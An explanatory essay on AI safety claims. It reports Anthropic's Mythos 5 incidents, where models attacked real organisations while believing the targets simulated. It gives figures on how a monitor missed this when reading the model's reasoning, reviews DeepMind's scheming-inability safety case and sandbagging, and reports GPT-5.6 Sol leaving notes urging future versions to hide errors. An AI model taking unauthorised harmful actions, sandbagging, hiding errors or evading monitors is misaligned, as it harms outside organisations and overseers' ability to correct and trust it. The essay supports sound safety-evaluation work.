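By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a security failure and two alignment problems: the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, it added that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

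Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had demanded answers from Anthropic, called its reply of 24 August insufficient. He complained that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents, and a week later it announced a fourth. He also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its assurance that the normal safeguards would have prevented the attacks, because it had withheld the logs.

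Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. It also tested its safeguards and found that the filters customers' versions use against cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it studied. But a separate monitor, which looks for dangerous behaviour after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the model had written that everything was simulated. Anthropic ran these tests itself, so they only partly answer Casar's objection.

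A misconfiguration explains how the models could reach the internet, but not what they did there. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where the model committed to its plan, and let different models choose the next step. With the connection equally open to each model, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Claude Opus 5 every time. The replays cover only one step and begin with Mythos 5's actions, so they are weak evidence of how the newer models would behave from the start.

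The letter's mistake was the phrase "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than", because the attacks had two causes. Its claim about goals is better supported. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing an aim beyond the exercise, and a model can act recklessly while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it. But a member of Congress who read the sentence quickly would probably have thought it cleared the models' behaviour as well as their goals.

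### Isolated, or taken to be isolated

A test's isolation determines whether a model can reach outsiders. The actions the model attempts may depend on how it represents its situation, and that representation can be wrong about whether the test is isolated.

| | Model treats the targets as simulated | Model treats the targets as real |
|---|---|---|
| Test is isolated | Harmful actions reach nobody | Harmful actions reach nobody, and the tester can see whether the model holds back |
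| Test is connected | Harmful actions reach real organisations, as with Mythos 5 | Depends on whether it stops: Opus 4.7 carried on, the research model stopped |

Anthropic rebuilt the situation in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Every time, the model had correctly taken at least part of the situation to be fake. No outsider was harmed, so the claim about isolated environments was true of all three models. Yet Mythos 5 behaved much as it had when outsiders were harmed. The percentages may be higher than in ordinary tests because the simulation software tried to provoke misbehaviour.

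Other experiments by Anthropic count against the conclusion that Mythos 5 is harmless when it believes its targets are real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the original run on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly said that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. The researchers then changed the evidence at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of continuations instead of 11%, but it took the forbidden kind of action about as often as before, in roughly 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place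 to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

Identifying the target as a real company wasn't enough to stop Opus 4.7 from attacking either, because the model treated the company as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its behaviour depended on whether it appeared to have permission.

The research model did stop when it identified its target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when the researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped in only about 5% of continuations. The good outcome was mostly luck, as it was for the shop whose bad assistant happened not to leak during its one-day trial.

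Testers can't directly control how a model interprets its situation, but they can control the prompt. Anthropic now advises them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open, the first sentence still applies, but the second is false, and a model that finds a real website may treat it as part of the simulation. Even so, an instruction's effect can fade. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. The runs in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of work, so one instruction at the start may not be enough.

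## Written safety cases and their outside reviews

Anthropic's cyber tests were safe only if the test machines were isolated, and those machines weren't. Developers can write down such conditions in a safety case, which Lee and colleagues divide into claims, arguments and evidence. Evidence might be a test result or a log, and an argument explains why the evidence supports a claim. A safety case for the version of the shop's assistant with the restricted database might contain the following.

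| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | If a shop runs release 4 with read-only access, the assistant will not show one customer another's order |
| Context | An online shop whose customers log in and type their questions |
| Sub-claim | The database returns only orders under the logged-in customer's number (evidence: an engineer's inspection) |
| Sub-claim | Each number belongs to one customer (evidence: a check of the records every Monday) |
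| Assumption | Customers log out of shared computers |

The top claim's "if" clause contains only some of the conditions. The rest are in the context, the assumption and the sub-claim about customer numbers, which is a fact about the shop. Quoting the top claim alone therefore overstates what the evidence supports. If a customer forgets to log out of a library computer and a stranger sees her order, the top claim is false as worded, but the full conditional isn't.

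Doubts about the parts also add up. If the shop is 95% sure of each sub-claim and of the assumption, the chance that at least one of the three is false could be as high as 15%. Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt a defeater. One defeater here is that the Monday check can't find two accounts that merge on Tuesday.

### Five kinds of claim

Lee and colleagues' taxonomy helps show how the wording of a top claim affects its meaning. The examples below are shortened from theirs, and the last column gives the reading each wording suggests.

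| Type | Example | Reading it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | X is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces | Guarantee, although "acceptably" permits some failures |
| Comparative | X is at least as safe as version Y on misuse benchmarks | Comparison of rates |
| Constrained | X is safe when authorised employees give it text from internal sources | Guarantee or generalisation within the limits |
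| Capability-limited | X cannot connect to the internet | Guarantee |
| Threshold-based | X's remaining risk is within tolerable bounds | Statement about a rate |

A claim that one AI system is as safe as another can be true even if both are dangerous. In the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, comparisons often relied on a baseline whose safety wasn't reported. "No worse than the old version" can mean that the data rule out a higher failure rate, or only that they don't show one. If the old assistant leaks in 1 of 100 test conversations and the new one in 4 of 100, the difference isn't statistically significant, so a vendor could call the new one "no worse" in the weaker sense.

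"Cannot" also covers two situations. A system may be unable to connect to the internet because an engineer removed the connection, which another engineer can check. Lee and colleagues call this control-based. In their other example, a system "cannot initiate tasks" without a human instruction because of how the model behaves. Evidence for that usually comes from observing the model, so it supports a lawlike regularity at best, not the guarantee that "cannot" implies.

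Most of the safety cases in the studies make conditional claims and support them with tests. No more than a tenth of the studies connect the claims to monitoring after release, so it is often unclear how anyone would learn that a condition no longer held.

### A model that "could not" cause severe harm

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim was that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Because of the "even if", DeepMind had to show only that the model lacked the necessary abilities, not what its aims were.

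Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining the argument. Let H stand for severe harm, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for basic situational awareness, meaning that a model knows enough about its own situation to make use of it. DeepMind argued as follows:

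1. H → (S ∧ A): a misaligned model needs both abilities to cause severe harm.
2. ¬S ∨ ¬A: this model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore ¬H: this model could not cause severe harm.

The logic is valid, and the conclusion still holds if DeepMind is wrong about one of the two abilities. But the reviewers doubt that harm requires both abilities. A prompt might give a model information that it would otherwise need situational awareness to discover. A model might also not need stealth if the people in charge approved of what it was doing. If either ability is enough, the first premise becomes H → (S ∨ A), and DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both.

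DeepMind supported its claim that a model would need stealth by comparing the model with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. In the diagram of the argument, DeepMind makes the stronger claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm".

The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.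 Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold, but the losses from the CrowdStrike update exceed it, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with sabotage. They still weaken its argument, because a model could sabotage a system with a change that looked like a mistake. That would take less stealth than a long secret campaign, though the model would still need to have access to the right system and know what to change.

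The top claim's domain is also unclear, because "internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The claim's strength varies too. DeepMind's abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, which allows a small chance of error that "could not" rules out.

### Eleven tests of about three abilities

DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task unless it changes a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Barrett and colleagues therefore count the 11 as about three distinct tests.

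Suppose a situationally aware model has a 50% chance of failing any one test. If the 11 results were independent, it would fail all the tests only 1 time in 2,048. If the nine similar tests always gave the same result, it would fail all the tests 1 time in 8, so 11 failures would be much weaker evidence that a model lacked situational awareness.

A model could also fail because it gives up too easily or uses tools badly. The tests mostly take place in a single session, so they don't cover what a model with memory might learn about its situation over many sessions. The reviewers describe a realistic deployment as having 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, but DeepMind mainly tests one of them, the language model.

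The five stealth tests are more varied, but only two give substantial support to DeepMind's claim. In one, the model has to cover up traces of its own actions, and in the other it has to get forbidden content past a monitor. A third test, of long-term strategy, adds little because a model could fail it through poor planning. The remaining two give weak support at best. One of them tests whether a model can steer people's decisions, and models succeeded undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

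### Failing on purpose

A model might also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then show only the least it can do. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying.

The formula for a search that finds nothing also applies here. Suppose we initially think there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model with the ability would reveal it half the time, one test that doesn't find it lowers our estimate to about 2.6%. If the model would always hide the ability, our estimate stays at 5% however many tests we run.

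Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's reasoning is circular. To fail a test on purpose without anyone noticing, a model needs some situational awareness and stealth. DeepMind can trust the scores only if the model lacks these abilities, but the scores are its evidence that the model lacks them. This problem affects both halves of the argument at once, so having two abilities to rule out gives less protection than it seems to.

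A model that plans poorly and knows little about its situation probably couldn't sandbag well. This would be a reasonable defense of DeepMind if there were separate evidence of those weaknesses, such as poor results on tasks where the model has a strong incentive to perform well. The reviewers' request for proof that no sandbagging occurred seems too demanding, since nobody knows how to provide it. They also found that DeepMind had used no technique to reduce the risk, which is a fairer complaint.

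### What DeepMind's evidence supports

The reviewers find that the safety case does not yet justify its conclusion "in the strong form stated". They don't claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. The conclusion may well be true even though this argument doesn't establish it.

They find moderate support for two weaker claims. One is that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. The other is that the models DeepMind tested don't reliably discover and remove hidden obstacles of the kind in its tests. They find only weak support for the claim that a model lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. The evidence supports a conditional claim something like "if the model meets one of these tasks in a single session, set up as in the tests, it will usually fail". To extend this claim to real use, DeepMind would have to show that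 it still holds when the model has memory, different tools and better prompts.

DeepMind had anticipated many of these objections. It listed sandbagging, small and noisy human comparison groups, and the possibility that an AI could act too fast for its overseers, but expected the case to hold for the near future. Mary Phuong, a DeepMind researcher, clarified the top claim for the reviewers before they began, and DeepMind was able to comment on a draft of the review.

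The reviewers judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make that decision or had published it as exploratory research. Undefined terms and gaps are easier to forgive in research. They also praised DeepMind for laying out its argument so explicitly, which allowed them to find the faults.

### Safe because the tests found nothing?

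In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise this way of writing safety cases more generally. Assurance researchers study how to justify confidence in aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. British nuclear regulators introduced formal safety cases in 1965, and advocates of safety cases for AI often cite this history. Feakins and colleagues point out that the history is a poor reason to trust AI safety cases that leave out the methods that made the earlier ones work.

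Feakins and colleagues mainly object to when AI developers write safety cases. In traditional industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers tend to write one for a finished model and argue that it is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design. Engineers test what happens when an engine hits a bird, but that test is only one part of the safety argument. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision already made.

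This criticism also applies to Anthropic's November 2026 statement that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The statement is a useful warning about cases like DeepMind's, which depend almost entirely on evaluations. But some claims have other support, such as an engineer's inspection of the shop's database, and even a sound evaluation can't support a claim that covers untested situations.

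Evidence from development can help with untested situations if it explains why a system behaves as it does. It probably helps less for language models than for engines. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will withstand a bird strike, but a developer who changes a model's training data often has to wait and see what the model does. Lee and colleagues similarly say that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. Good records of training would still be useful because they could show whether training had rewarded the behaviour being tested for.

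### Four claims about OpenAI's models

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, to examine evidence of this kind. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's team will examine whether models try to undermine safety or control measures, which it calls subversion. thezvi quotes OpenAI's wording of the four claims Apollo will assess, and each has a different logical form.

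| Claim | Form | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Training did not incentivize subversion" | Causal claim about the past | Training that favoured subversion |
| "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion" | Generalisation about tests | One successful test, if the claim allows no exceptions |
| "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" | Claim about a past record | One attempt |
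| "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" | Claim about what would happen | Reasoning that nobody could have detected |

The claim about training depends on what counts as an incentive. Suppose a flaw in the grading software meant that a model would have received full marks for switching the grader off, but the model never tried. Training would have rewarded subversion but never actually did. Apollo will be able to examine the training data, rewards and the model's reasoning, and to question versions of the model saved during training. If subversion becomes more common as training proceeds, this suggests a cause. The clearest test would be to retrain the model without the suspect reward, but that could be very expensive. Even if the claim is true, a model might have learned to subvert its controls from something it read.

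"Strong" is hard to define in the claim about tests. If no test elicits subversion, a sceptic can always say that the tests weren't strong enough. Apollo could address this by setting a standard in advance, for example that a strong test must expose a model that researchers have deliberately trained to be subversive. It would also help to know whether the claim covers only the tests that OpenAI and Apollo run or every strong test that anyone could devise. If none of their tests elicits subversion, that settles the narrower claim but gives only limited support to the broader one.

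The claim about internal use is unconditional, but it covers only a finished period and not future use. People can know it is true only if they would have noticed an attempt at subversion, so confidence in it depends on how good the monitoring was. If monitors have a 1 in 2 chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, they have a 1 in 16 chance of missing all of four attempts and a 1 in 2 chance of missing a single one. An empty log is therefore good evidence against frequent subversion but poor evidence against a single attempt.

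A claim that monitors *would detect* subversion would fill this gap. The actual claim uses "detectable", which is weaker, because a careful human might spot reasoning that the actual monitor misses. Anthropic's monitor, for example, would probably have missed the Claude Mythos 5 attack even with access to the model's reasoning. The claim also concerns reasoning, so it may not cover a model that acts without writing any down. And if models have never attempted subversion, Apollo would have no real cases to test the monitor on and would have to plant some.

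All four claims also need a specified model version and a definition of subversion. UA.News reports that OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. If that counts as subversion, and if the agreement covers this model, Apollo will have to explain what in training led to it. The notes wouldn't necessarily refute the claim about internal use, because they appeared in training.

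ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will have the evidence to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". But UA.News reports that Apollo, one of the assessors, has access only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two public reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but readers could still be unable to see the evidence behind them. thezvi welcomes the project but objects that it gives assessors much less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

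In December 2025, Apollo Research judged GPT-5.2 "unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming" (*Scheming research*), which is much more cautious than saying it could not cause such harm. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Declining is a useful option because the evidence may not allow an assessor to call a claim either true or false. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, outside evaluators might soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control.

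### Knowledge that could turn out to be wrong

Safety cases can contain mistakes, but *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) argues that a good one can still give a developer fallible knowledge that its system is safe. The paper's main example is a system that predicts when a hospital patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Its developers may know that it is acceptably safe if their conclusion is true, they have good evidence for it, and they use a reliable method to form beliefs from that evidence. The evidence doesn't rule out error, though, and the claim might fail at another hospital or with untrained staff.

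They also separate a factual question from a question of values. The factual question is whether the system wrongly declares more than, say, 2% of patients ready. People must also judge whether 2% is acceptable before anyone can say that the system is "safe enough". If two reviewers disagree about a safety case, it helps to find out which of these questions they disagree about.

Admitting that a safety claim might be wrong doesn't make the claim itself weaker. Suppose a shop's assistant handles a million conversations. "We are 90% sure that the assistant never leaks" leaves a 10% chance of at least one leak, while "we are sure that it leaks in at most 10% of conversations" allows leaks in up to 100,000 of them. A safety case should therefore state separately how strong its claim is and how confident its authors are in it.

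Kaas and Habli suggest that developers follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have adequate evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). DeepMind's "could not" seems to break the maxim of quality, because the evidence supports only a weaker claim. The maxim of quantity explains why omissions can mislead. A buyer who reads "the assistant protects customer data" will assume the vendor would have mentioned merged accounts if they mattered.

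Kaas and Habli apply the maxims to several imagined conversations. In one, a regulator asks whether the ventilator system's use of ethnicity, gender and age could bias its predictions. The developer answers that these features have almost no influence, and admits that nobody has trained a version without them. This is a good answer because it includes a limitation the regulator needs to know about. In another conversation, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will be right about him. She says that there are always risks, that the system only assists her, and that she is confident it will be correct. Kaas and Habli find this suitable for a patient without technical training, but he would learn more from an error rate such as "it is wrong about 1 patient in 20", which he could easily understand.

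Their account also assumes that the claim is true and that the speaker wants to persuade the listener of it efficiently. A reviewer can't assume this, because the reviewer's job is to find out whether the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that DeepMind's model was unsafe to deploy, to counteract the developer's bias towards its own conclusion. Anything that counts against the claim is relevant to a reviewer, even if the developer's case would be more persuasive without it.

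### Can a claim have too many conditions?

A manager might complain that claims like these are useless. She has to decide whether to install the assistant, and she can't tell from a sentence with twenty qualifications. Her complaint has some support in Grice's maxim of quantity, which is partly a rule against saying too much.

If a condition holds in every shop that could buy the assistant, the vendor can leave it out of the top claim and state it only in the full safety case. The top claim should keep the conditions that could change the buyer's decision. For example, "About 10 leaks per million conversations, if merged accounts make up no more than 0.1% of them" has one condition, which the manager can check.

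She can also use the conditional claim to decide whether to install the assistant. Suppose the assistant saves the shop $50,000 a year and each leak costs it $2,000. With a million conversations, ten leaks cost $20,000, so installing the assistant is worthwhile for the shop, though she should also consider the harm to customers. The shop would break even at 25 leaks, which corresponds to merged accounts making up 0.25% of conversations, so she can monitor that share and reconsider if it approaches this level. The false claim that the assistant will not leak would give her no such warning.

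The complaint is harder to answer for catastrophic harm, because nobody has comparable figures. An executive who learns that a model usually fails DeepMind's 11 tests still doesn't know whether it is safe to use. The evidence doesn't settle that question, and replacing the careful claim with "could not cause severe harm" would only hide the problem. The executive can at least use the qualifications to decide what to do next. If the tests covered only single sessions, for instance, the executive could keep the model's memory switched off until somebody has tested it with memory on.
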